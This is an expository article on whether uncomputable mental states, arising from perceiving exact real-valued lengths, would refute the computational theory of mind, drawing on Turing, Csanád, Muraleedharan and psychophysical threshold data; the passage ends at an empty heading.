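# Uncomputable mental states and the argument from perceiving real numbers

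## Computable numbers, uncomputable states and the computational theory of mind

An uncomputable mental state would be a state of mind whose exact description includes a number that no computer program can produce. Such states matter to philosophers because of computationalism, also called the computational theory of mind, which holds that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can produce almost any of the real numbers (the numbers that mark the points on a continuous line). Lengths, brightnesses and durations seem to vary continuously. So if a person who looks at a stick perceives its length as an exact real number, that perception is almost certainly uncomputable, and it seems that the mind could not be a computation.

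### Turing machines and computable numbers

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing sums on squared paper and reduced the activity to its simplest steps. The result was an idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares and a head that scans one square at a time, and it is always in one of finitely many internal states. Turing thought finitely many states of mind were enough for the human calculator too. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction in which the head moves and the next state.

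Liesbeth De Mol describes a small Turing machine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. It has two states, here called A and B, and starts in state A on a blank tape.

| State | Symbol to write | Move | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | one square right | B |
| B | 1 | one square right | A |

The machine writes 0, steps right and switches to state B. Then it writes 1, steps right and switches back to state A, and it keeps printing 010101… for as long as it runs. More complex programs need longer tables but the same kind of machine. In the 1930s, several logicians proposed their own definitions of an algorithm, some of which look nothing like a tape and a head, and all of them turned out to cover exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. That is why computer scientists treat "no Turing machine can do it" and "no algorithm can do it" as the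 same claim.

A real number is computable if some Turing machine can produce its digits to any precision requested. The little machine above computes one. Its output, read as binary digits after the point, is 0.010101…, or 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3.

The square root of 2 is also computable, although its digits never settle into a repeating pattern. A program of a few lines can start with the interval from 1 to 2 and keep halving it, each time keeping the half that contains the root, until it reaches any desired precision. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, which is too big, so the root lies below 1.5. The square of 1.25 is 1.5625, which is too small, so the root lies above 1.25.

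For π, Turing used the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). Because the terms shrink and alternate in sign, the error after any number of terms is less than the first term left out, so two thousand terms guarantee an error below one thousandth. Computing a number requires both a program that gets closer and closer to it and a way to work out how close the program has got.

Turing showed that *e* and all real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients are computable too. Uncomputable numbers are hard to think of, because the ordinary ways of specifying a number tend to provide a method for calculating it.

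### Why almost all real numbers are uncomputable

Almost all real numbers are nonetheless uncomputable, and the proof is short. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so one can list all programs in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. Every program then has a finite position in the list. Removing the programs that do not compute a number between 0 and 1 leaves a list of programs whose outputs c₁, c₂, c₃, … include every computable number in that interval.

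Now lay a short segment over each number on the list: length 0.005 over c₁, 0.0025 over c₂, and half as much again each time. The lengths add up to 0.01. All the computable numbers between 0 and 1 therefore fit inside one hundredth of the line. Nothing depends on the choice of 0.01, though. Start with a shorter segment and the total drops below any positive figure one cares to name, which means that the computable numbers have a total length of zero. The same goes for any other interval. The uncomputable numbers take up all the room, and a point picked at random from the line is uncomputable with probability one. (The covering trick also shows that no list could contain all the real numbers, a fact that Georg Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century.)

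The computable numbers form a list, but no program can print it. This resolves an apparent problem that Turing raised himself. We can define a number that differs from c₁ in its first digit, from c₂ in its second digit, and so on. That number cannot be on the list, yet the recipe for it sounds like a program, which would make the number computable. But no program can follow the recipe, because it would have to strike out the programs that get stuck and keep the ones that go on producing digits forever, and no program can tell them apart in general.

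The best-known version of this obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and print "yes" if that program stops when given its own text, and "no" if it runs forever. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which runs H on whatever text it receives, then loops forever if H prints "yes" and stops if H prints "no". When D is given its own text, it stops only if H has printed "no", and runs forever only if H has printed "yes". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

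This gives a specific uncomputable number. Given a list of all programs, we can define a binary number *h* between 0 and 1 whose *n*th digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops when fed its own text and 0 if it never does. Every digit has a definite value, so *h* is a definite point on the line. But a machine that produced the digits of *h* would do what H was supposed to do, so no such machine can exist. Turing's 1936 example is similar but uses machines that never stop printing digits.

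A program can still approximate *h* by running all the programs side by side, starting with every digit at 0, and changing the *n*th digit to 1 if the *n*th program stops. Every digit is eventually correct, but a 0 might mean "never stops" or "has not stopped yet", so this method lacks the guarantee that came with the series for π. No program can produce all the digits of *h*, but any finite stretch is computable. Some program has the first million digits typed into it and prints them, even if nobody knows which program that is. So every uncomputable number has computable numbers as close to it as anyone likes, and no measurement with a margin of error, however small, could show that a quantity was uncomputable.

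### Uncomputable states and uncomputable processes

An uncomputable state is one whose exact description includes an uncomputable number. Most physical theories allow lengths to take any real value. If they are right, a steel rod's length in metres is almost certainly uncomputable, so the rod is in an uncomputable state. This does not make the rod do anything remarkable.

An uncomputable process yields the values of a function that no Turing machine computes. An example would be a box with a keypad and a lamp. For every whole number *n* typed in, the lamp would turn green if the *n*th program stops when given its own text and red if it runs forever. Nobody has built such a box. Computer scientists call what it would do hypercomputation. Its inputs are whole numbers and its outputs are two colours, so each can be written down exactly.

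So a thing can have an uncomputable state without carrying out any uncomputable process, and a process that operates on uncomputable states can itself be computable. For example, doubling a number in binary means moving the point one place to the right. A simple program can do that to any incoming stream of digits, including the digits of *h*, without having to compute *h*.

What would it take to get from the rod to the box? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses a recipe: find a quantity whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem, then read off whichever digit is needed. A rod exactly *h* metres long would do. But someone would have to prepare or measure the rod with unlimited precision, and there is no evidence that anybody can do either. (The same idea comes up in work on neural networks whose connection weights are exact real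 numbers.)

Randomness is a less clear case. An observer could watch a radioactive sample and write down 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every second in which none does. If decay is truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests, an infinite sequence recorded this way would be uncomputable with probability one. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects, with good reason, the idea that the sample computes anything. Nobody can choose a function beforehand and get its values from the sample, or repeat the run to check an answer. Even if no Turing machine would produce the sequence, the sample doesn't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't.

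The question about minds depends on this difference between states and processes. If people perceive exact lengths, then their minds, like the rod, have uncomputable states. But computationalism is a claim about what minds do, so the obvious way to refute it would be to find a mind that works like the box. An argument based only on states like the rod's needs a further premise, such as that the mind does something with the endless digits, or that being in exactly that state, in every digit, is part of having that particular mind.

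### Computationalism, functionalism and realisation

Computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system, as Michael Rescorla explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. They don't claim that the brain contains a Turing machine's tape, and they can allow that it has a finite memory, does many things at once and may move from one state to the next by chance. Some of them also count analog computation, which works on continuous quantities, so real numbers pose less of a threat to their view at the outset. The argument threatens the version on which a Turing machine could carry out the computation that makes something a mind.

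Functionalism is a different thesis. It holds that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, whatever plays that role. Janet Levin's *Functionalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) uses pain as an example. On a deliberately crude version of the theory, pain in any creature is whatever state tends to be caused by injury and tends to cause worry, a belief that the body has been harmed, a wish for the state to end, and wincing or moaning.

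Realisation is the relation between a mental state and the physical state that plays its role. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays the role of pain in humans, it realises pain in them, and something quite different might realise pain in a silicon-based Martian. Several physical states can also realise the same state within a single system, and computers depend on this. A memory chip stores a 1 if the voltage at a certain point falls within a certain range, so infinitely many exact voltages realise the same 1. The exact voltage is presumably as uncomputable as the length of the rod, but nobody concludes from this that the chip isn't computing.

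For the argument from perception to work, the uncomputable number therefore has to belong to the mental state itself, to what the person perceives, and not just to the tissue that realises it. Real-valued voltages in neurons aren't enough, because chips have those too.

Many people confuse functionalism with computationalism. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, points out that functionalism requires only causal relations, and that not every causal relation is a computation unless every physical process computes. A functionalist can therefore hold that some causal relations that matter to the mind are not computational. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of functional description they consider critical, and the computational level is only one of five.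 For instance, someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a whole organism interacts with its environment can reject computationalism and remain a functionalist.

Simulating a mind is different from having one. A computer that simulates the weather calculates numbers that approximate what the air will do, but, as Rescorla remarks, no rain falls inside it. Scientists also model rivers and rocks on computers without supposing that rivers and rocks compute. So even a program that approximated a human brain to any desired accuracy would not, just by doing so, prove that brains compute or that the program had a mind. Computationalists answer that minds are more like arithmetic than like weather, since a simulated calculator really does add. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that a simulation is not automatically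 an instance of the thing simulated but can be one if the machine that runs it has the right causal organisation inside. On this account, a lookup table that an observer merely labels as a mind does not qualify.

The distinction between simulating a state and having it also helps the computationalist. Suppose that someone's perception of a stick included an exact, uncomputable length. No program could generate every digit of that length, but for any margin of error, some program could approximate it that closely. Theorems about real numbers can't settle whether the approximation would be a different mental state or the same one realised slightly differently, because the answer depends on what makes a mental state the state it is.

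Whether any mental states are uncomputable depends largely on what perception is like, including how finely people can tell one length or brightness from another. Whether such states would refute computationalism is a separate question, which depends on what they could do in a mind. Someone could consistently accept that uncomputable mental states exist and deny that they refute computationalism.

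## The argument from perceiving real numbers

The argument that perception makes the mind uncomputable has five steps.

1. People perceive quantities that vary continuously, such as length.
2. Within some range, each exact value of such a quantity would put the perceiver in a different mental state.
3. So there are uncountably many possible mental states, and almost all of them are uncomputable.
4. A Turing machine has only countably many configurations.
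5. So the mind is not a Turing machine.

A collection is countable if its members can be put in a list, possibly an endless one, in which each has a finite position. The whole numbers, computer programs and computable numbers are all countable, but the real numbers are not.

### A line between 10 and 11 centimetres long

Suppose Maria looks at a pencil line between 10 and 11 centimetres long. According to step 1, the line could have had any length in that range, with no smallest amount by which two lengths can differ, and Maria sees its length.

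Hardly anyone would deny that if the line had been 10.9 centimetres long instead of 10.1, Maria would have seen a longer line and been in a different mental state. Step 2 extends the point to lines of 10.1 and 10.1000001 centimetres, and to lines whose lengths first differ in the thousandth decimal place. Maria need not notice or describe these differences, but each length has to give her a different mental state, not the same mental state realised by slightly different brain activity.

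Step 3 follows because each length between 10 and 11 centimetres is paired with a different one of Maria's possible states. If no list can hold all the lengths, no list can hold all the states. Almost all the lengths are uncomputable, and so are the states paired with them. If the line grew smoothly from 10 to 11 centimetres over a few seconds while Maria watched, she would pass through all of these states, computable and uncomputable.

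A Turing machine's configuration at a given moment consists of its internal state, the position of its head and the symbols on its tape. A machine that starts with a finite input has written on only finitely many squares by any given moment, so a finite string of symbols can describe its configuration. Finite strings can be arranged in a list, which means the possible configurations are countable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing machines are also countable, so the configurations of all Turing machines together are countable too.

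If Maria's mind were a Turing machine, each of her mental states would correspond to at least one configuration. Two different mental states could not share a configuration, because then something other than the computation would determine which one she was in. There are fewer configurations than mental states, so her mind is not a Turing machine.

The step from 3 to 5 depends only on how many states there are, not on the fact that most of them are uncomputable. A Turing machine can have a configuration that stands for an uncomputable number. For example, a programmer can decide that a tape with the single letter *h* on it stands for the number *h*, whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem. But no programmer can assign a different tape to every real number in a range.

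The argument also depends heavily on the word "mental" in step 2. Like the memory chip with its voltages, a digital camera pointed at the line may have a different physical state for each exact length, but its processor still does nothing a Turing machine couldn't do.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2006) pointed out in *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* that reasoning of this kind applies to anything that moves, since one uncomputable quantity generally turns into another when an object changes speed. That seems to refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can compute. Piccinini concluded that such an easy refutation had to be a mistake. The argument from perception avoids the same objection only if exact lengths affect Maria's mind, and not just her eyes.

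### Other versions of the argument

The argument has no standard statement. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies fourteen prominent objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. This argument is not among them, though the list was not meant to be complete. The closest are the objection from Gödel's theorem, the objection that consciousness depends on chaotic processes that digital computers can only approximate, and the objection that consciousness requires analog processing.

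In their scheme, an objection about inputs and outputs has to be based on a problem that conscious beings can solve and digital computers can't. The argument from perception isn't based on one, because Maria may do nothing with the exact length of the line.

Turing (1950) considered an early, related objection based on the continuity of the nervous system. A small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse, so one might not expect a machine with discrete states to mimic a nervous system. This objection is about how nerves produce behaviour and does not involve perceiving real numbers or counting states.

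The John Templeton Foundation's *Can Digital Computers Ever Achieve Consciousness?* argues that perceived qualities, such as the red of a rose, are fundamentally analog, not digital. But analog does not mean continuous. On the philosopher Corey Maley's account, which Campero and colleagues describe, a representation is analog if its own magnitude changes along with the magnitude it stands for. A stack of coins with one coin for every vote is analog in this sense, although its height goes up in steps. So experiences of red could be analog and still come in a finite number of shades, in which case there would be no uncountable set of states for step 3.

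The forum post *Only what is alive can be conscious* relays the argument that brains work in continuous physical time, whereas an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps. On this argument, a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that any mental state depends on the exact value of a duration, to every decimal place.

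Other philosophers have considered how many thoughts are possible, rather than how many perceptions. Curtis, in *On There Being Infinitely Many Thinkable Thoughts*, replies to an argument by Porpora (2013) that there are infinitely many thoughts that people could physically think. A brain with only finitely many possible states could not have a different state for each of them. But a Turing machine can have a different configuration for each whole number, and so for each thought about a whole number. The thoughts would outnumber the configurations only if they were uncountable.

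Rasmussen (2015), in *Building thoughts from dust*, uses a theorem of Cantor's to reach a larger infinity. There are more ways to pick out some members of a collection than there are members. For example, one can pick out seven different groups from three objects, and the same principle holds for infinite collections. Rasmussen argues that one can identify a distinct mental property for any group of physical properties, however arbitrary, so there are more mental properties than physical ones. A human being may not be able to have each of those mental properties, because most groups drawn from an infinite collection follow no rule, so there is no short way to think of them.

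### Csanád's theorem about brain states

The closest thing to a proof comes from Csanád (2022), in *Is there a physical continuum?*. Máté Csanád, a physicist in Budapest, was not trying to refute computationalism. He wanted to show, without relying on any particular physical theory, that some physical quantities really are continuous, and he used the human brain to do it. He made five assumptions:

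1. The brain consists of finitely many ingredients (cells, molecules or particles, say), each with its own set of possible states.
2. A state of the whole brain is a combination of the states of its ingredients.
3. For any real number one picks, a mathematically trained person could think of a Cauchy sequence that tends to it.
4. Different thoughts correspond to different brain states.
5. Thinking of Cauchy sequences with different limits corresponds to different brain states.

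A Cauchy sequence is an infinite sequence of numbers whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another as the sequence goes on. For example, 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141, … is a Cauchy sequence that tends to π. Csanád uses these sequences because mathematicians can construct the real numbers from Cauchy sequences of fractions.

His first three theorems concern a brain with finitely many ingredients. If each ingredient has finitely many states, so does the brain. If each has at most countably many, so does the brain. With two ingredients, one can number the states of each and list the pairs in order of their sum: (1,1), then (1,2) and (2,1), then (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and so on. Every pair gets a finite position, and one can add a third ingredient in the same way. But if at least one ingredient has as many possible states as there are real numbers, and none has more, the brain has exactly that many.

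The fourth theorem shows why the number of ingredients has to be finite. Infinitely many ingredients with two states each would be like an endless row of switches, and each setting of the switches would spell out the binary digits of a real number. Such a brain would have a continuum of states without any continuous quantity in it. Csanád rules this out because a brain has finite energy and mass. (He concedes that one could imagine infinitely many photons whose energies add up to a finite total, but sets the idea aside as needlessly complicated.)

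By assumption 3, there is a thinkable sequence for every real number, and by assumptions 4 and 5, thoughts of sequences with different limits need different brain states. So there are at least as many brain states as real numbers, which is Theorem 5. (The inequality sign in the theorem's formula points the wrong way, but the wording is "at least".) It follows that at least one ingredient of the brain must have at least as many possible states as there are real numbers, so there is a continuum in the physical world (Theorem 6).

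These counting theorems are useful even if one rejects the conclusion. For instance, the LessWrong post *Keeping it less than real* objects to the claim that there are uncountably many possible people by pointing out that a brain has a finite size and contains a finite amount of matter. The objection also needs a limit on how many states each particle can have, because if a single particle in the brain could be at any exact point within a millimetre, the brain would have uncountably many possible states.

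The weak point of Csanád's proof is assumption 3. He defends it by arguing that if there were a real number for which nobody could think of a sequence, that fact would help us construct a way of thinking about it. But nobody can give an example of a whole number that nobody has ever thought of, because giving the example means thinking of it. Such numbers still exist, since people have only ever thought of finitely many. Likewise, the fact that nobody can point to an unthinkable real number doesn't show that every real number is thinkable.

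A person could think of an endless sequence either by grasping a rule that generates it or by going through all its terms one by one. Nobody has enough time to go through all the terms. Rules can reach even some uncomputable numbers. For example, the method of approximating *h* by running all programs side by side produces a Cauchy sequence that tends to *h*, and anyone who understands the method has thought of the sequence. But rules are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many of them, and most real numbers have none.

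Csanád acknowledges that finite algorithms clearly cannot cover all the members of a continuum, that some readers may therefore find assumption 3 unnatural, and that all his conclusions depend on it. He suggests that the brain may not be bound by finite algorithms or a finite set of symbols. But anyone who uses his theorem against computationalism assumes from the start that people can do what no algorithm can. A computationalist can accept every step of the proof and treat it as a reason to reject assumption 3.

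Perception seems to avoid this problem. Maria doesn't need a rule to pick out the line's length, because the line is in front of her, whatever its length. In effect, the argument from perception replaces the assumption that we can think of any real number with step 2, the claim that each exact length would put her in a different state.

### Muraleedharan's robot

Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, argues from action instead. The argument concerns a hypothetical humanoid robot with human strength and senses and a Turing machine for a brain. Someone picks an environment at random and gives the robot infinite time to do every task a human could do there. An environment is a box-shaped region of space containing a collection of objects. Muraleedharan describes each object with finitely many whole numbers, so there are countably many possible objects but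 uncountably many possible collections of them.

Each environment has its own endless list of tasks, so he argues that each needs its own endless sequence of actions. There are then uncountably many sequences to generate, but Turing machines can generate only countably many. He concludes that the robot would fail in some environments, and that no Turing machine can achieve human intelligence.

But he defines a task as a finite sequence of actions, and every finite sequence is computable, just as any finite stretch of *h* is. For example, a program could contain a list of all the movements for carrying a laptop from a cupboard to a desk. A single program can even list every finite sequence of movements from a fixed basic set, shortest first, and it will eventually reach the sequence for any given task. So a Turing-controlled robot can do any task that a human can. No human has ever given an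 infinite performance, which is the only kind that could be uncomputable.

He also counts only the sequences that a machine could generate without perceiving its surroundings, although he gives the robot human senses. A short program for picking up the nearest object will produce different movements in different rooms. A program that copies its input can produce uncountably many endless outputs if it can receive uncountably many endless inputs. There are uncountably many collections of objects only because some collections are infinite, and no human could finish tidying up an infinite collection.

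A second argument in the same paper brings in positions. An agent on a line starts at 0 and can either move forward at a fixed speed or stand still. Its first decision holds for half a unit of time, its second for a quarter, its third for an eighth, and so on, so that it makes infinitely many decisions in one unit of time. If *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂, … are the decisions, with 1 for moving and 0 for standing still, and the speed is 1, the agent ends up at

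x = u₀/2 + u₁/4 + u₂/8 + …

The agent's decisions are the binary digits of its final position. An agent that alternates between moving and standing still, starting with a move, has the digits 0.101010… and stops at 2/3. If a Turing machine works out all the decisions in advance, the final position is a computable number. Muraleedharan compares such an agent with one that takes each decision from a measurement of a quantum system, which gives 0 or 1 at random. The second agent could therefore stop anywhere between 0 and 1.

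The mathematics is right, but the second agent gains very little from it. If the unit of time is one second and the speed is one metre per second, everything after the fiftieth decision changes the final position by less than the width of a proton. A Turing-controlled agent that copied the first fifty decisions would stop within that distance of the same place. The random agent also cannot aim at an uncomputable position. Like the radioactive sample, it ends up somewhere that no program would have specified, but nobody can choose the place beforehand. Even the Turing-controlled agent passes through uncomputable positions whenever it moves, so it only lacks the ability to be at one of them exactly when the time is up.

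Csanád and Muraleedharan also contradict each other. Csanád concludes that some part of the brain has a continuum of possible states. Muraleedharan denies that a physical system could store real numbers and compute with them, citing the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. He gets his uncomputable sequences from infinitely many quantum measurements instead. His argument therefore doesn't support step 3, which requires a single perception, at a single moment, to come in uncountably many varieties.

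### Naming a real number and perceiving one

The argument from perception can look stronger than it is if we don't distinguish between seeing something that has an exact length, seeing it as having exactly that length, and having a symbol for that length.

Someone who looks at a crowd of 4,817 people sees a crowd that has an exact number of members, but doesn't see it as a crowd of 4,817. If one more person joined, the crowd might look the same to them. Similarly, Maria sees a line that has an exact length, if lines have exact lengths at all. That is a fact about the line, and it is equally true of what the camera photographs. Step 2 requires her mental state to be different for every exact length. This doesn't follow from step 1, so a defender of the argument needs an independent reason to believe that her mental state differs in this way.

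On the website AskPhilosophers, someone asked whether humans, unlike computers, can represent infinitely many numbers with arbitrary precision. Andrew Pessin (2014) replied that writing or thinking "pi" isn't enough to show this, because a symbol for an infinite expansion isn't itself infinite. The clearest proof would be a person who could hold all the digits of π in mind at once, and nobody can. Computers can also use the symbol just as well as humans. For example, an algebra program can work out that the sine of π is exactly 0 without producing any digits of π.

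A person can use a name to refer to an exact length without ever having seen a line of that length. But any one language has only countably many names and descriptions, so naming cannot give anyone uncountably many mental states. The argument has to rely on perception to get uncountably many.

Step 2 does not require Maria to perceive every digit of a length. A column of mercury has a different height for every temperature, though it contains no digits. Maria's perception of length could work the same way, through a state that varies smoothly as the line grows, with no numbers in her head. Pessin's point is therefore a stronger objection to Csanád's assumption about thinking of real numbers than to the claim about seeing lengths.

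Maria could not settle the matter just by attending to her own experience. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee distinguishes whether a single experience is continuous, as when someone looks at a cloudless sky, from whether the whole range of possible experiences of some kind is continuous. Step 2 is about the range, but people introspect the experience they are having, not the range of those they could have had. So even if the sky looks perfectly smooth, that is no direct evidence that there is a separate experience for every exact length of a line.

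### Where critics can resist

Someone who doubts that nature contains exact real-valued quantities can reject step 1, at least as a claim about the line. Most objections, though, are to step 2. People can't notice a change in length unless it exceeds a certain fraction of the whole, known as the Weber fraction, so 10.1 and 10.1000001 centimetres look the same to them. Critics infer that the two lengths produce the same mental state, and a defender has to explain how mental states could differ when the person can't tell them apart. Random disturbances in the nervous system make this harder, since they blur the later digits before anything in the brain can respond to them. If only finitely many values make a difference to the mind, there are not uncountably many states for step 3 to count. (Gödel disputed a similar assumption of Turing's, that the human mind has only finitely many states.)

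Step 4 is true of machines that start with a finite input. If the tape can hold infinitely many digits from the start, there is a different configuration for every real number, so the machine no longer has too few. A defender of the argument who thinks that Maria receives an endless string of digits from the world therefore has to explain why a machine couldn't receive the same string.

Even someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 can question how much step 5 achieves. A computationalist might reply that a program that got the length right to a billion decimal places would have the same kind of mind as Maria, with slightly different contents. A functionalist who isn't a computationalist can simply accept step 5.

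## How finely people perceive magnitudes

Step 2 of the argument from perception requires a different mental state for every exact length of Maria's pencil line. Nobody can inspect mental states directly, but psychologists have spent more than 150 years measuring how much two lengths, brightnesses or durations must differ before people can tell them apart.

### How psychologists measure a threshold

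In a typical experiment, a volunteer sees two lines and has to say which is longer, guessing if necessary. One line, the standard, always has the same length, and the other varies from trial to trial. If the two are almost equal, the volunteer is right about half the time, which is what pure guessing would achieve. If they differ a lot, the volunteer is nearly always right. In between, the proportion of correct answers climbs smoothly, and there is no point at which differences suddenly become visible. Experimenters therefore have to choose a cut-off. They often call the difference that produces 75% correct answers the threshold, or just-noticeable difference. (Other procedures, according to *A review of human sensory dynamics*, put the cut-off anywhere from about 65% to 80%.)

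In *The Visual Perception of Three-Dimensional Length*, Norman, Todd and colleagues (1996) used this method on three members of their team. Each observer saw a red line on a screen 85 centimetres away for 1.5 seconds, then a blank screen for the same time, then another red line. The standard was 6 or 9 centimetres long, and the other line was 1, 3.5, 6 or 8.5% longer or shorter. When the two lines were parallel, the observers' thresholds were 2.53%, 3.25% and 4.16%, an average of 3.3%. Nineteenth-century experimenters had found values of 1 to 3%. When the lines pointed in random directions, thresholds rose by about a third, and when they also pointed into or out of the screen, thresholds were about ten times as high.

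The percentages were the same for both standards. A threshold of 3.3% is 2 millimetres for a 6-centimetre line and 3 millimetres for a 9-centimetre line. Ernst Weber had found the same pattern with lifted weights in the nineteenth century, and psychologists call it Weber's law:

ΔI = k × I

Here I is the size of the magnitude, ΔI is the smallest change that people notice, and the constant k is the Weber fraction.

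Ozana (2025), in *Difference thresholds in 3D space depend on perceived size, not depth*, got similar figures from twenty students who picked the longer of two bars on a screen. The threshold was 1.1 millimetres (roughly 3.1%) for a 3.5-centimetre bar and about 1.5 millimetres (roughly 2.3%) for a 6.5-centimetre bar. In another experiment, students adjusted one bar until it matched another, and the thresholds were more than twice as large. Part of that gap arises because Ozana defined the threshold there as the standard deviation of the students' settings, which is about one and a half times the 75% point for a bell-shaped spread of errors.

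If Weber's law held exactly, the threshold for Ozana's longer bar would have been 2 millimetres, so the law is only approximate here. Baranski and Petrusic (1992), in *The discriminability of remembered magnitudes*, found that judgements of line length violated it outright. Still, most measurements fall in a narrow band. *Grasping follows Weber's law* gives an expected range of 2 to 6% for visual size. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception* reports that people can judge the position of one mark relative to another to within about a sixtieth of the distance between them.

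People are worse at judging durations. Listeners in *The Effect of a Regular Auditory Context on Perceived Interval Duration* needed a difference of about 18 milliseconds to tell intervals apart at 330 milliseconds, and 34 at 660, which is 5 to 6% in both cases. *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered* reports that the smallest difference twenty people could notice averaged 13% for skin vibrations lasting 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

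Haigh, Apthorp and Bizo (2020), in *The role of Weber's law in human time perception*, tested whether the fraction stays constant from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Their 24 participants compared pairs of tones, and the fraction was 9 or 10% throughout. But this figure is hard to compare with the others. They took the tones that a participant had judged longer than the standard and divided the standard deviation of their durations by the mean. All the tones were within 16% of the standard, so guessing every time would have given about 11%, and making no mistakes would have given between 5 and 6%. The measure had so little room to vary that it was bound to look fairly constant.

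No single fraction describes how finely people perceive brightness, because the eye keeps adjusting to the light around it. According to *Light adaptation controls visual sensitivity by adjusting the speed and gain*, Weber's law fits some observers well over much of the range of light levels and others only roughly. In the experiments reported in *The time–intensity uncertainty principle in vision*, people judged a light's brightness better when it stayed on longer, but judged its duration less well.

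### Counting the steps from 1 centimetre to 10 metres

Weber's law makes it possible to estimate how many lengths a person can tell apart. Suppose the fraction is 3.3%, the average in the experiment by Norman and colleagues. Starting from 1 centimetre, the next distinguishable length is 1.033 centimetres, the one after that is 1.033 × 1.033, and so on. Ten metres is a thousand times as long as a centimetre, so the number of steps is the *n* for which 1.033 multiplied by itself *n* times equals 1,000:

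n = ln 1000 / ln 1.033 ≈ 6.91 / 0.0325 ≈ 210

Information theorists measure such a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight questions can single out one of 256 items, so picking one of 210 lengths takes a little under eight bits. The table shows the same calculation for other fractions.

| Weber fraction | Steps from 1 cm to 10 m | Bits | Steps from 10 cm to 11 cm |
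| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 700 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 2% | about 350 | 8.4 | 5 |
| 3.3% | about 210 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 6% | about 120 | 6.9 | 2 |

These sums assume that the fraction is the same for a ten-metre line as for a six-centimetre one, which is doubtful. An error here hardly matters, though, because the number of bits grows slowly as the number of distinguishable lengths increases. An observer ten times as sharp as the average in that experiment could tell about 2,100 lengths apart, which takes only about 11 bits.

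Picking out one real number, such as an exact length, from a continuous range takes infinitely many bits. Each yes-or-no question can halve the interval that contains the end of Maria's line, so if the end is somewhere between 10 and 11 centimetres, 24 questions would locate it to within a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre). Uncountably many lengths would still be possible after those 24 questions, or after any other finite number.

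According to step 2, lengths of 10.1 and 10.1000001 centimetres would put Maria in different mental states. These lengths differ by one nanometre. Her threshold at 10.1 centimetres would be about 3.3 millimetres, more than three million times that difference.

A difference below the threshold may still have some effect. Because the proportion of correct answers rises smoothly with the size of the difference, somebody with a threshold of 3.3% should still pick the longer of two lines that differ by 1% about 58% of the time. If the curve keeps the same shape all the way down, Maria would be right very slightly more often with even a nanometre's difference than with none. An experimenter would need about 150 trillion trials to detect this. Those trials would take more than 20 million years at four and a half seconds each, which is how long the two lines and the blank screen took in the 1996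 experiment.

A smooth curve is weak evidence for a continuum of states, even if, as a defender of step 2 might argue, every exact length affects the probability of Maria's answers. Imagine a device that adds a random error to a length and then rounds the result to the nearest centimetre. It would report 11 centimetres slightly more often for a line of 10.41 centimetres than for one of 10.40. Its curve would be as smooth as Maria's, even though it reports only whole numbers.

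### Bits per second

Psychologists measure thresholds by asking people to compare stimuli. People do much worse at absolute judgement, where they have to identify one stimulus at a time. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments of this kind in a paper on "the magical number seven". Listeners could reliably identify only about six tones of different pitch, and the average capacity across several senses was about 2.6 bits, or six or seven categories. The same listeners could have told hundreds of tones apart in pairs. Miller's limit therefore has more to do with labels and memory than with how finely people hear, and it doesn't imply that Maria has only seven possible perceptions of length.

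Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, extended this kind of estimate to whole activities. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a rate for perception alone, because the solver studies the cube before moving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so perceiving one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits per second. Some activities are faster, such as reading (28 to 45 bits per second) and recognising objects in line drawings (30 to 50), but Zheng and Meister regard 10 as a typical order of magnitude.

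These figures are weaker evidence against the view that people take in exact real numbers than they appear to be, because the method assumes part of the answer. Zheng and Meister ignore whether a typist strikes a key in 91 or 92 milliseconds, because the text comes out the same. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only information that changes the outcome of a task. If Maria's mental state varied with every exact length but she never did anything with the variation, the rate would not include it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the rate also leaves out the unconscious signals that control movement, and would be far higher with them.

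Zheng and Meister also estimate that the light-sensitive cells in the eye can take in more than a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the rate at which people act on information. This figure, which doesn't depend on any task and is finite because of noise, is the better one for assessing step 2.

### Where the precision goes

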